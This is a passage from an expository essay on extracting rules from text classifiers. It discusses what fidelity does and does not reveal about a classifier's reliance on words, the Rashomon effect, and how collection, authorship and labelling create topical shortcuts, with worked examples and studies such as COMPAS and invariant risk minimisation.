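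Researchers can avoid this problem by stating which documents the rules are meant to explain, then testing the rules on difficult examples of that kind. For the emotion rules, these would include property articles that the SVM labelled "other emotion" and articles on other subjects that it labelled with the target emotion. If the SVM recognised regret in any subject, it would disagree with the rules on many of the articles about other subjects. A random sample of business news might contain very few of these.

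### What fidelity implies about accuracy

With two possible labels, a fidelity score also limits how accurate the rules can be. Let a be the accuracy of the classifier and r the accuracy of the rules. Let x be the share of documents on which the rules disagree with the classifier and are right. The classifier is then right on the remaining disagreements, whose share is 1 − F − x. The rules gain x relative to the classifier and lose 1 − F − x, so

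r = a + x − (1 − F − x) = a + F − 1 + 2x

The smallest possible x is 0, which gives the lower limit. The largest is either 1 − F, if the rules are right in every disagreement, or 1 − a, if they correct every error of the classifier, whichever is smaller. This gives

a + F − 1 ≤ r ≤ 1 − |a − F|

The lower limit holds exactly when a and F add up to at least 1, which is true for any useful classifier and rules. If a classifier is 90% accurate and the rules have 98% fidelity, the rules must be between 88% and 92% accurate.

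For the long reviews in Bologna and Hayashi's study, the limits on the rules' accuracy are 72.9% and 99.9%, and the rules' accuracy was 78.3%. Solving the equation for x gives 2.7%. The rules and the SVM disagreed on 13.5% of these reviews, so the SVM was right in four out of five disagreements. For the short reviews, the limits are 69.8% and 82.2%, the rules' accuracy was 74.3%, and the SVM was right in almost two-thirds of the disagreements.

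When x is above zero, anyone refining the rules faces what Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, because correcting the classifier's errors raises the rules' accuracy but lowers their fidelity. In Zhou's own research, one configuration of an extraction algorithm gave high fidelity with moderate accuracy, and another gave the reverse. The choice between them depended on which of his two goals the rules were meant to serve.

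According to the equation, correcting the classifier's errors can raise the rules' accuracy by at most 1 − a, and each percentage point gained this way lowers their fidelity by one point. Rules for a 99% accurate classifier can therefore gain at most one point, while rules for the short-review SVM, which misclassified about 24% of the reviews, could in principle gain about 24.

These limits apply to models that predict labels. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied models that predict a number, measuring fidelity and accuracy by R², where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, but its R² for the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network. A linear model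 trained directly on the costs reached 0.78.

That last result is unsurprising, because ordinary linear regression finds the linear model that best fits the actual costs, and a linear model fitted to anything else is unlikely to beat it. The fall from 0.87 to 0.67 matters more, because it shows that the 8% of variation the surrogate failed to copy included much of what made the network useful.

Eshbaugh's other real-world experiment used house prices in California. He trained the models on areas with middle incomes and tested them on similar areas and on the richest tenth of areas. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle-income areas but better in the richest ones, where the network's predictions had become much less accurate. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both tests, so it did not reveal this reversal.

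### Fidelity and the words in the rules

The remedies so far compare only outputs, so they don't show whether the rules contain sensible words. For both of their review collections, Bologna and Hayashi list the words that the leading 20 rules in each run required to be present. For the long reviews, many of these words clearly express an opinion, such as "worst", "boring", "stupid", "hilarious" and "memorable". For the short reviews, where fidelity was higher, the most common ones include "movie", "but", "with", "an" and "too". "Movie" pointed to a negative review and "film" to a positive one.

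The comparison shows that rules with 93.8% fidelity can require less meaningful words than rules with 86.5% fidelity, but not that higher fidelity makes the words worse. Bologna and Hayashi removed words that occurred more than 500 times from the long reviews but kept frequent words in the short ones, so "with" and "an" were probably available only in the short reviews. A review of about 21 words is also less likely to contain a word like "hilarious". A naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each word by how much more often it occurs in one class than in the other, also ranked "movie" among the most negative words in the short reviews and "film" among the most positive, so the extraction method did not create these associations.

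Most conditions in the leading rules require a word to be absent. In every run, the rule that covered the most training reviews did not require any word to be present. It excluded 36 to 73 words for long reviews and 389 to 480 for short reviews. The rules for short reviews that required "movie" also excluded 96 to 182 other words.

The lists are long partly because a linear SVM adds up word weights, so a few words of praise can outweigh one "stupid". A rule that requires "stupid" can match the SVM reliably only if it also requires the absence of words that might reverse the SVM's prediction.

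Much of a rule's meaning can come from the words it excludes. One rule labels a long review positive if it contains "performances" and none of 18 other words, among them "awful", "boring", "unfunny" and "worst". It was right in ten cases out of eleven. "Performances" mostly shows that the text is about a film, while the absence of the other words indicates a positive opinion. Someone who looked only at the required word would underestimate how well the rule fits the labelled concept, but few people could keep 18 exclusions in mind, let alone 480.

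Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, found a similar mismatch in models that score school essays. They used almost 13,000 responses to each of three writing tasks, and trained separate language models to score "Expression" and "Conventions", which includes grammar and punctuation. They then built surrogates from 61 measurable text features, such as sentence length and vocabulary. On essays held back for testing, the surrogates reproduced the models' scores with an R² between 0.81 and 0.95.

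Hemenway and Wolfe next calculated the share of each surrogate's feature importance that fell on features matching the scoring guide for that trait. The share was 90–95% for Expression but only 12–18% for Conventions. The models may have scored Conventions by something other than grammar and punctuation, which would be a concept gap. But the features measured grammar crudely, checking for only some subject-verb agreement errors. If the models did respond to grammar, the surrogates may have had to copy them using other features, which would be a surrogate gap. The high R² is compatible with either explanation.

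*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested the same assumption on large language models to find out when an open model can help explain a closed one. It compared the models' predictions, internal mechanisms and *attributions*, which measure how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Models that agreed in their predictions or mechanisms did not necessarily agree in their attributions.

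## How can rules and classifier agree while relying on different words?

Two models can give the same labels while using different words if those words usually occur in the same articles. Suppose a classifier labels an article as regretful whenever it contains "slump", while the extracted rule tests for "estate". The table shows how often each combination of the two words occurs in two samples of 1,000 articles.

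| Words in the article | Classifier | Rule | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "estate" and "slump" | flag | flag | 190 | 50 |
| only "slump" | flag | no flag | 10 | 150 |
| only "estate" | no flag | flag | 10 | 10 |
| neither | no flag | no flag | 790 | 790 |

In the first sample, the classifier and the rule agree on the 190 + 790 = 980 articles that contain both words or neither, so fidelity is 98%. They disagree on the 20 articles that contain only one of the words. Fidelity here depends on how journalists use the two words, and it would be just as high if the classifier tested for "estate" and the rule for "slump".

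The rule also does well on stricter measures. A constant rule would score 80%, so this rule's skill is 0.9. Its fidelity is 95% on the flagged articles and 98.75% on the others, so its balanced fidelity is about 97%. The rule covers every article, and its figures would be similar on new articles from the same source.

The second sample might come from a later year, when property has recovered but shipping and tourism are in a slump. The classifier again flags 200 articles, but only 50 of them mention estates. Although neither the classifier nor the rule has changed, fidelity falls to (50 + 790)/1,000 = 84%, skill falls to 0.2, and the rule finds only a quarter of the flagged articles. The classifier flags every article on shipping that contains "slump", whereas someone who had taken the rule as an explanation would expect it not to flag shipping news.

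*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of internal fidelity. The rule would fail these tests even on the first sample, because its labels depend entirely on "estate", a word that has no effect on the classifier's labels.

A tree learner that could choose between both words would avoid this mistake. The classifier's labels in the first sample have an entropy of 0.72. Splitting on "slump" lowers it to 0 and splitting on "estate" lowers it to 0.13, so the learner would choose "slump". It might choose "estate" if "slump" were missing from its inputs, or if the two words appeared in exactly the same texts, so that the splits tied. It might also choose "estate" if the classifier added up many words and "estate" tracked the total better than any other single word.

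### Features that always coincide

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can have perfect fidelity to a classifier while using completely different features. They write L(E, B) for the share of cases in which an explanation E and a classifier B give different labels, so fidelity is 1 − L(E, B).

Their proof needs only one example with two features. The first, x₁, is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, and the second, x₂, always equals x₁. The classifier uses only x₂ and the explanation uses only x₁:

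B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Since x₁ = x₂ in every case, x₁ ≥ 0 holds exactly when x₂ ≥ 0 does. The two labels therefore never differ:

L(E, B) = P(E(x₁, x₂) ≠ B(x₁, x₂)) = 0

The same argument holds for any function g, not just a threshold at zero. If a classifier applies g to x₂, an explanation that applies g to x₁ copies it perfectly. In the news example, this would happen if "estate" and "slump" always appeared together. A larger test set from the same source wouldn't reveal the difference, because it would contain no article with only one of the words. Someone would have to write such an article, or delete one of the two words from an existing one.

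Real features rarely coincide perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove an approximate version. It concerns rules that may not mention certain features, such as race, although the classifier B uses them. Let E be the best rule set for B without this ban, and let B₊ be the classifier that best imitates B without the banned features. Let ε_R be the share of cases in which B₊ and B disagree, and let ε_A be the extra disagreement that the ban causes when rules copy B₊. The best permitted rule set for B₊, called E₊, then satisfies

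L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

The proof works because E₊ can differ from B only where E₊ differs from B₊ or B₊ differs from B. If B₊ differs from B in 2% of cases and E₊ differs from B₊ in 3%, then E₊ differs from B in at most 5%.

In the first news sample, banning "slump" gives ε_R = 0.02, because the best remaining classifier tests for "estate". A permitted rule can copy that classifier exactly, and an unrestricted rule can copy B exactly, so the other two terms are zero. The formula then guarantees at least 96% fidelity, and the actual fidelity is 98%.

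Lakkaraju and Bastani took records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States and built a classifier that used race and gender to predict who would flee or reoffend. They then had a program search for rule sets that mentioned neither. Two such rule sets had a fidelity of 97.3% and 98.2% on held-out cases, and most of the law students who saw one of them said they would trust the classifier. A rule set that did mention race and gender reached 98.9%, so leaving them out lowered fidelity by at most 1.6 percentage points.

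The classifier was itself a readable set of rules, so we know exactly which features it used. The rule set with 98.2% fidelity also used earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court, which the classifier did not. Lakkaraju and Bastani were looking for misleading rules, so their result shows that high-fidelity rules can mislead but doesn't estimate how often they do. But researchers can impose a similar ban by accident if they give a tree learner only some of the words that the classifier uses.

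### Many small weights, one antecedent

SVMs and decision trees also treat groups of similar words differently. A linear SVM's margin is 2/√(w₁² + w₂² + …) wide, so training for a wide margin keeps the sum of the squared weights small.

Suppose k words always have the same frequency x. Together they contribute (w₁ + … + w_k)x to the score, so the labels depend only on the total weight w = w₁ + … + w_k. The sum of the squares can be rewritten as

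w₁² + … + w_k² = w²/k + (w₁ − w/k)² + … + (w_k − w/k)²

The terms after w²/k are never negative, and they are all zero only if every weight equals w/k. The SVM therefore splits the total weight equally among the words. With a total of 6 and three words, equal weights of 2 give a sum of squares of 12. Putting all the weight on one word would give 36 and produce the same labels.

The k words give a decision tree identical splits. The learner selects one of them, perhaps the first in its input file, and the others then provide no further information. The rules can therefore have a single antecedent where the SVM spreads weight over many words.

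A rule can test a word that the SVM does use and still greatly exaggerate how much the decision depends on it. Suppose "slump", "glut" and "vacant" each have a weight of 2 and b = −0.3. An article in which each has a frequency of 0.1 scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and gets the target label. Removing "slump" lowers the score to 0.1, so the label stays the same. The SVM's label changes only if a second word is also removed, which lowers the score to −0.1. But if the tree learner has produced the rule "if slump is above 0, then target", removing "slump" alone changes the rule's label.

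Words in real articles are seldom interchangeable, but strongly correlated words show a weaker form of sharing. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) present a regression method that penalises both the squares and the absolute values of the weights. They describe a "grouping effect", in which strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave the model together. *The Doubly Regularized Support Vector Machine* applies the same combined penalty to SVMs, with a similar effect.

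This depends on squaring the weights. If the penalty is the sum of their absolute values alone, three weights of 2 give the same penalty as one weight of 6, so the penalty doesn't favour equal weights. Zhu and Zou report that SVMs trained this way tend to keep only a few of several highly correlated variables. Such an SVM would resemble a tree more closely, although the two could still keep different words.

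In the Gulf news articles, "estate" almost always followed "real", so an article with a high value for the stem "estat" would almost always contain "real" too. An ordinary SVM would tend to spread its weight over both stems, but the four emotion rules use only "estat".

### Words the tree learner never saw

In the emotion study, the tree learner, See5, could choose only from the 200 most frequent stems, about 3% of the 6,484 that the SVM could use. Diederich set this limit because See5 could not handle all 6,484 efficiently. The 200th most frequent stem occurred 291 times in the 914 articles, or about once every three articles, while the SVM could also use stems that occurred only twice.

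Rarer words therefore could not appear in the rules, however much weight the SVM gave them. Diederich cites research by Thorsten Joachims showing that most rare words contribute something to text classification, and accepts that the rules may not completely capture what the SVM learned.

Giving See5 all the stems would have removed this obstacle, but its tree and the SVM would still have differed in form. Each split in a tree has to separate at least one article from the others, so a tree grown on 120 articles can have at most 119 splits and use at most 119 of the SVM's 6,484 stems. With only eight positive articles, it would normally stop growing far sooner.

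The 200 stems still allowed many different rules. The ten rounds of boosting used 19 stems, compared with three in the original rules. One tree assigned the target emotion to any article that used "war" often enough, and another to any article that contained a form of "house". Other trees used "dubai" or "monei", "iraq" or "declin", and "project" or "real".

These ten trees show how many different stems could help pick out the same eight positives. They are not equally good rival explanations, though, because each later tree served to correct the earlier ones.

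Diederich also tried another learner, a classification and regression tree, which gave the target emotion in two situations:

- "valu" is below 0.047 and "invest" is at least 0.275.
- "valu" is at least 0.047 and "currenc" is at least 0.016.

This second tree and the four See5 rules have no stems in common, although both came from the same SVM. A reader of the See5 rules would conclude that the SVM relies on mentions of property and supplies, while the tree would suggest investment and currencies. Diederich does not report how often the tree agreed with the SVM, so it may have matched the SVM less closely than the rules did.

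He sees some value in this variety, suggesting that several rule sets considered in turn may make an SVM more transparent than one. Several sets do reveal more of the vocabulary that accompanies the SVM's positive labels, but they can't show which of those words it relies on. And if all the sets come from the same 200 stems, none of them can include a stem outside that list.

The choice of rule set can also affect whether a reader concludes that the classifier recognises the labelled concept. Diederich thought that the stems "war", "iraq" and "declin" had emotional content at the time, unlike the stems in the four rules. A reader who saw only the rules containing "war", "iraq" and "declin" might have concluded that the SVM was recognising emotion.

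### The neural-network check

Diederich checked the rules using neural networks, and the results seemed to support them. He ran a sensitivity analysis, which ranks inputs by how much they affect a network's output. Networks with different structures, including one with 200 inputs and two hidden layers, repeatedly ranked "real" and "estat" among their top five inputs, and "suppli" also ranked highly.

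However, the analysis measured what the networks relied on, and the networks were themselves surrogates. In the news example, suppose someone trains a network on the classifier's labels but leaves "slump" out of the inputs. A sensitivity analysis would rank "estate" first, as the rule does, even though the classifier doesn't use that word. The networks in the emotion study had the same 200 inputs as See5, so they would probably have ranked "estat" highly whether or not the SVM used it. The result therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one of these possibilities to the other.

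The networks do at least make it less likely that See5 selected "estat" because of a quirk in how it chooses splits, since property stems were also useful to a very different kind of learner. Even this support is weak, because the networks had so few positive articles to learn from.

The high rank of both "real" and "estat" also fits weight sharing, since a network can use both stems of a correlated pair, whereas the four rules needed only one. The analysis also picked out "profit", which Diederich considered an emotional word but which none of the emotion rules contain. So surrogates with the same inputs could still emphasise different words. Diederich concedes that the rules point "only indirectly" to the criteria the SVM used.

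### Many equally good models

The disagreement between surrogates is an example of the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often have about the same error. Breiman (2001) named the effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, after the Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident.

Breiman gives the example of choosing the best five variables out of 30 for a linear equation. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. He sketches three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them, so the variables that seem to matter depend on which equation is chosen.

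Trees are especially prone to this. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. In the emotion study, that would mean removing about three of the 120 articles, and losing even one of the eight positives could have a considerable effect. Breiman found the same with a small neural network, which he trained 100 times on simple data from different random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

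These examples concern models that predict real outcomes, but the argument also applies to surrogates, which predict another model's labels. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that, because of the Rashomon effect, people who fit models to data could not determine which model had generated the data. In rule extraction, the classifier generates the labels, and the rules are supposed to show how. But many rule sets may fit those labels equally well, and D'Amour (2021) points out in *Revisiting Rashomon* that equally accurate models can process the information in the data in substantially different ways.

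### When agreement narrows down the words

Agreement is more informative when a sample contains enough articles with one word but not the other. Suppose "estate" and "slump" occur independently in a third sample of 1,000 articles: 40 contain both, 160 only "slump", 160 only "estate" and 640 neither. Suppose also that an unknown classifier can use only these two words, and that a rule that tests for "slump" agrees with it on 98% of these articles.

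If the classifier ignored "slump", it could match the rule on at most 80% of the articles, which it would do by flagging none of them. A fidelity of 98% therefore proves that it uses "slump". In the first sample, the same rule with the same fidelity would not prove this, because a classifier that tested only for "estate" would also match the rule on 98% of the articles.

The general condition compares the observed disagreement with the smallest disagreement possible without the word. Let F be the fidelity of the rules R. The classifier must use a word v if

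1 − F < the minimum of P(g(x) ≠ R(x)) over all classifiers g that ignore v

The minimum depends on which classifiers the researcher considers possible. With thousands of other stems and only 120 articles, it will usually be zero, because some combination of weights on the other stems can nearly always reproduce any given set of labels. To draw a conclusion about one word, the researcher needs many more articles or good reasons to rule out most of these classifiers.

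Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, offer a way to measure how much agreement narrows things down. They first define how much a single model relies on a variable, or on a group of variables:

model reliance = error after scrambling the variable / error before scrambling it

Scrambling a variable means giving each case the value from another, randomly chosen case. A result of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a result of 2 means scrambling doubles the model's error. Fisher and colleagues then find the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a chosen type whose error is close to that of a good reference model. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model of that type relies on the variable, but if it is 1, at least one doesn't.

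They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect it, so they studied models that imitated its scores for violent reoffending, using data on 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The table gives the range of reliance among models whose error was within about 10% of the reference model's.

| Group of variables | Reliance of the reference model | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
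|---|---|---|---|
| Age, number of prior offences, whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 | 3.61 |
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.56 |

In the first row, agreement narrows down what a model could be relying on. Every good imitation relied on age, prior offences and type of charge, since scrambling them raised its error by at least 77%. Agreement doesn't settle whether a model relies on race and sex, because some good imitations ignored them, while scrambling them raised the error of others by up to 56%. Someone who looked only at the reference model would have seen a reliance of 1.09 (a 9% rise in error) and missed this uncertainty.

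To apply these ranges to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that at least one of the good imitations relies on each group as much as COMPAS does. They can't check this without access to the program. The ranges also do not rule out that COMPAS relies on a proxy missing from the data, such as something correlated with age, instead of on age itself.

The analysis is more informative about a group of closely related variables than about each one alone. Fisher and colleagues note that when two variables contain much the same information, a model can predict well with either, so the range for each becomes wide. The same applies to "estate" and "slump" in the first sample. A fidelity of 98% can't show which of the two words the classifier uses, but it does show that the classifier uses at least one if no other words track them.

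For the emotion SVM, a natural group would be the property stems "estat", "real" and "hous". To show that the SVM relied on at least one of them, Diederich would have needed rules that matched it closely on new articles, and evidence that stems outside the group could not do the same. But in cross-validation, the trees matched the SVM less often than giving the same answer every time would have. The rules based on "valu", "invest" and "currenc" also suggest that stems with no special connection to property could fit at least some of the SVM's labels.

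## How do topical words come to stand in for the labelled concept?

If the emotion SVM did rely on "estat", the four rules described it fairly, and the problem was in what the SVM had learned. Its only information about regret came from the labelled articles. A stem can gain weight if it helps separate the articles with one label from the rest, whatever the stem means.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 business articles mention "estate", and 20% of articles express regret, whether or not they mention the word. The first row of the table describes this neutral collection, and each of the other rows describes it with one change.

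| Change to the neutral collection | "estate" articles labelled "regret" | "estate" articles labelled "other" | Share labelled "regret" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Collection: researchers leave out 60 property articles that express no regret | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Authors: a gloomy property columnist adds 60 articles, all regretful | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Labels: 30 property articles that express no regret get the label anyway | 50 | 50 | 50% |
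| Real link: property prices fall, and 30 more of the property articles express regret | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The 900 articles without "estate" stay the same throughout, with 180 labelled "regret" and 720 "other".

Logistic regression makes the effect on the weight easy to calculate. Like a linear SVM, it adds up one weight per word, but it converts the total into a probability. If its only input is whether an article mentions "estate", the best-fitting weight is

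weight = ln [(regret with "estate" / other with "estate") / (regret without / other without)]

In the neutral collection this is ln(0.25/0.25) = 0. In each of the other four rows it is ln(1/0.25) = ln 4, or about 1.39, so the weight alone can't show where it came from. The last two rows even have identical counts, although 30 labels are wrong in one and none in the other. Someone would have to read the articles to tell them apart.

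"Estate" would get less weight if the inputs included more words and some of them identified regret better, but the emotion SVM could not use the stem "regret" itself.

### How the texts were collected

Researchers seldom sample at random when they want examples of something rare. By one estimate, only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 might contain as few as ten. Waseem and Hovy therefore searched Twitter for words likely to accompany abuse, and in 2016 they published a set of 16,165 tweets, 35% of which were abusive. In *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer examined how this search affected the dataset's vocabulary.

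The searches had returned many tweets about women as football commentators, often containing sexist remarks. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the four words most strongly associated with abuse. In another set of tweets, collected almost at random, the top ten such words were all insults or obscenities.

Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football and sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were, so at least 325 of the 350 flagged tweets were false alarms.

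This problem was not apparent from the original test scores. The classifier's F1, which combines precision and recall, was 80.5 on held-out tweets from the same set. That was suspiciously high, because fewer than half of the abusive tweets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms. On a different set, where such words were more common, the same kind of classifier reached only 71.8. Removing 25 topic words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, lowered the F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. When the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets labelled five other sets, its F1 was between 53 and 62.

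Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model biased collection as a person who discards some texts and draws new ones. Suppose a share p of the articles with a certain word deserve the label, and the person discards a fraction r of those that don't. The share with the label among the remaining articles is

p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

In the table's second row, p is 0.2 and r is 60/80 = 0.75, so the formula gives 0.5. When the two labels are equally common to begin with, it reduces to the paper's formula, 1/(2 − r). Neither formula depends on the number of articles, so collecting more of them in the same way doesn't remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues assume only that the results are often similar to those people produce, not that people work this way.

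How texts are collected also determines what else they contain. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a non-linear SVM to tell messages in an atheist newsgroup from messages in a Christian one. It labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly, but an explanation of one of its decisions gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" isn't a topical word, but it occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheist newsgroup.

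The explanation came from a surrogate fitted around a single message, so on its own it is weak evidence of what the SVM relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the SVM on 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, which had no newsgroup headers. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A second SVM, trained after someone had removed many of the suspect words by hand, scored 88.6% on the held-out newsgroup messages and 69.0% on the web pages. The first SVM had scored higher on the held-out messages, so choosing between the two by that score would have picked the worse one. Headers can't explain the first SVM's whole fall in accuracy, because the second also lost almost 20 percentage points, and web pages differ from newsgroup messages in many other ways.

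### Who wrote the texts

Removing the headers did not solve the newsgroup problem, because the SVM then relied on the names of frequent posters. If a few people write most of the texts with one label, anything typical of them, including their favourite subjects, predicts that label.

In the Waseem and Hovy set of abusive tweets, one account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore do well on the "racist" label by recognising a single person. Wiegand and colleagues point to two later systems that used information about authors and got good results, but whose developers had tested them only on this set.

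Having many authors doesn't remove the problem if each label comes from a different group of people. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and paid 400 online workers a dollar each to write fake ones. A linear SVM distinguished the real reviews from the fake ones with 89.8% accuracy, while three students who judged 160 of the reviews scored between 53% and 62%.

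The study controlled for topic unusually well. The fake and truthful reviews covered the same 20 hotels, were all positive, and had similar lengths. The study also tested the SVM only on hotels it had not seen in training. Even so, the words with the largest weights for "fake" included "chicago", "hilton", "luxury" and "husband", and those for "truthful" included "floor", "bathroom" and "small".

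Ott and colleagues take this as a sign that liars have trouble inventing spatial details, which agrees with earlier psychological research. If so, "bathroom" is really linked to honesty. But the workers who wrote the fake reviews had received each hotel's name and website, so they could easily mention Chicago and the Hilton. The genuine reviews came only from people who had posted on TripAdvisor before. "Husband" may therefore reflect who writes fake reviews for a dollar rather than lying itself. Comparing truthful and fake reviews by the same people would help separate these explanations.

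### How the labels were assigned

The labelling errors in the table's fourth row show on a small scale what the clustering may have done in the emotion study. Because these errors follow the articles' subject, they give the classifier a consistent pattern to learn. Random mislabelling, by contrast, would affect articles with and without "estate" equally often and would weaken every word's association with the label.

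Sometimes the label exists before the text. In SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, the label indicates whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote sentences to fit these labels, and an easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. The word "nobody" therefore appears almost only in contradictions.

Weaker associations affect classifiers too. Gardner and colleagues gave a language model trained on SNLI single words in place of sentences. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the data with the 50 least associated. The model's probability for the label was, on average, 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first group. The words most strongly associated with "neither" were "for" and "to". One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

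### Real links between subject and concept

A topical word can predict a label even when the sampling is fair, the authors are varied and the labels are correct. Native Greek speakers probably write about Greece more often than other people. A classifier meant to recognise them by their English can use mentions of Greece without learning anything about their English.

Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, trained a neural network to identify a writer's native language from about 260,000 Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages. Its accuracy was 52.5% on new posts from the same forums, which dealt with Europe, and 25.7% on posts from unrelated forums, against 10% for guessing. The words most strongly associated with each language were nearly all names of countries, cities and politicians, such as "stockholm" for Swedish and "macron" for French. The choice of European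 forums must have strengthened these associations, so the way the data was collected played a part here too.

To reduce the network's use of subject matter, Kumar and colleagues developed a training method with five steps:

1. Score how strongly each word is associated with each native language, and use the scores to estimate which language a post's vocabulary points to.
2. Train the network to predict the author's native language from an internal summary of the post.
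3. Train a second network, the adversary, to recover the estimates from step 1 using only that summary.
4. Retrain the first network so that it still predicts the native language but the adversary can do no better than treat all ten languages as equally likely.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a new adversary each time, while also keeping the old ones.

The fifth step is necessary because, when trained against a single adversary, the network kept the topical information in a different form, and a retrained adversary could find it again.

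The table compares the ordinary and the adversarial network. "Masked" means that the researchers hid the top 20 topical words in the test posts.

| | European forums | Other forums |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary network, masked | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| Adversarial network | 48.8% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial network, masked | 38.7% | 21.6% |

Masking topical words lowered accuracy on European forums by 19.7 percentage points for the ordinary network and 10.1 for the adversarial one, so adversarial training reduced reliance on these words. However, the adversarial network was less accurate than the ordinary one even on the other forums, where avoiding topical words should have helped most.

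The method worked better on essays from an English test. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.4% on essay questions that were not in the training data, and barely fell on questions that were.

According to one measure of importance, the adversarial network relied mainly on function words such as "the", "in" and "of", which learners of English often misuse. But "greece" and "finland" still ranked highly on a second measure, so some topical information remained.

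The first step also limits where the method can be used, because it treats any word strongly associated with a label as topical. This does little harm when identifying a writer's native language, since the useful evidence is spread across many function words, each only weakly associated with a label. When identifying regret, it would suppress "unfortunately", which expresses regret, along with topical words such as "estate".

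Essay scoring may involve another real link, which could explain why Hemenway and Wolfe's surrogates matched the scoring guide so poorly for Conventions. All six surrogates, three for Expression and three for Conventions, had the same leading feature, a measure of cohesion that combines the overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. For each writing task, the surrogates for the two traits shared 15 to 18 of their top 20 features.

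Students who write long, connected essays may also tend to punctuate well, so a model could accurately predict punctuation scores from length and cohesion. The human raters could also have contributed if a good general impression of an essay led them to give it higher grammar scores. Some of the mismatch may come from the list that linked features to the scoring guide, because one researcher drew it up and nobody checked it independently.

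### Words whose link to the label varies

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested if a shortcut's origin affects whether training can remove it, comparing three origins. In *selection bias*, the choice of texts creates the association, as in the table's second row. In *confounding*, a hidden common cause affects both the label and the word, as when one columnist's habits determine both mood and subject. A *label-generated feature* arises when the label comes first and shapes the text, as with "nobody" in SNLI.

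The study used *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which requires training data from at least two sources, called environments. IRM looks for a classifier that is the best possible one in every environment at once. In its practical form, training minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the classifier's score, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, w is a multiplier applied to every score, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the scores already suit an environment, changing w slightly does not lower the loss there, so the derivative is zero.

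Suppose 50% of the articles containing "estate" are labelled "regret" in one year and 80% in the next, while 20% of all other articles have that label in both years. If "estate" is the only input, its best weight is ln 4 = 1.39 in the first year and ln 16 = 2.77 in the second. No single weight is best for both years, so relying on "estate" is penalized, while relying on a word that predicts regret equally well in both years is not.

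Grunenwald and colleagues created each type of shortcut in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In one experiment they inserted "moon" or "sun" throughout the book reviews. The inserted word matched the label in 70% of reviews in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test reviews. Ordinary training reached 11.7% accuracy on the test reviews, and IRM reached 67.2%.

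IRM did better in all nine combinations of shortcut and collection, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points on texts where the shortcut still worked. IRM could remove all three types of shortcut, provided their strength differed between environments. When it did not, IRM had no difference to detect and behaved like ordinary training.

Most of these shortcuts were artificial, and the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. They also tested a natural association, between gender and profession in short biographies, varying its strength between the training environments and reversing it in the test set. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%.

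Actors' names were harder to neutralise. The researchers inserted Morgan Freeman's name into some positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's into some negative ones. After ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 57.4%. With a strong IRM penalty, accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%, but the classifier was also less accurate on unaltered reviews.

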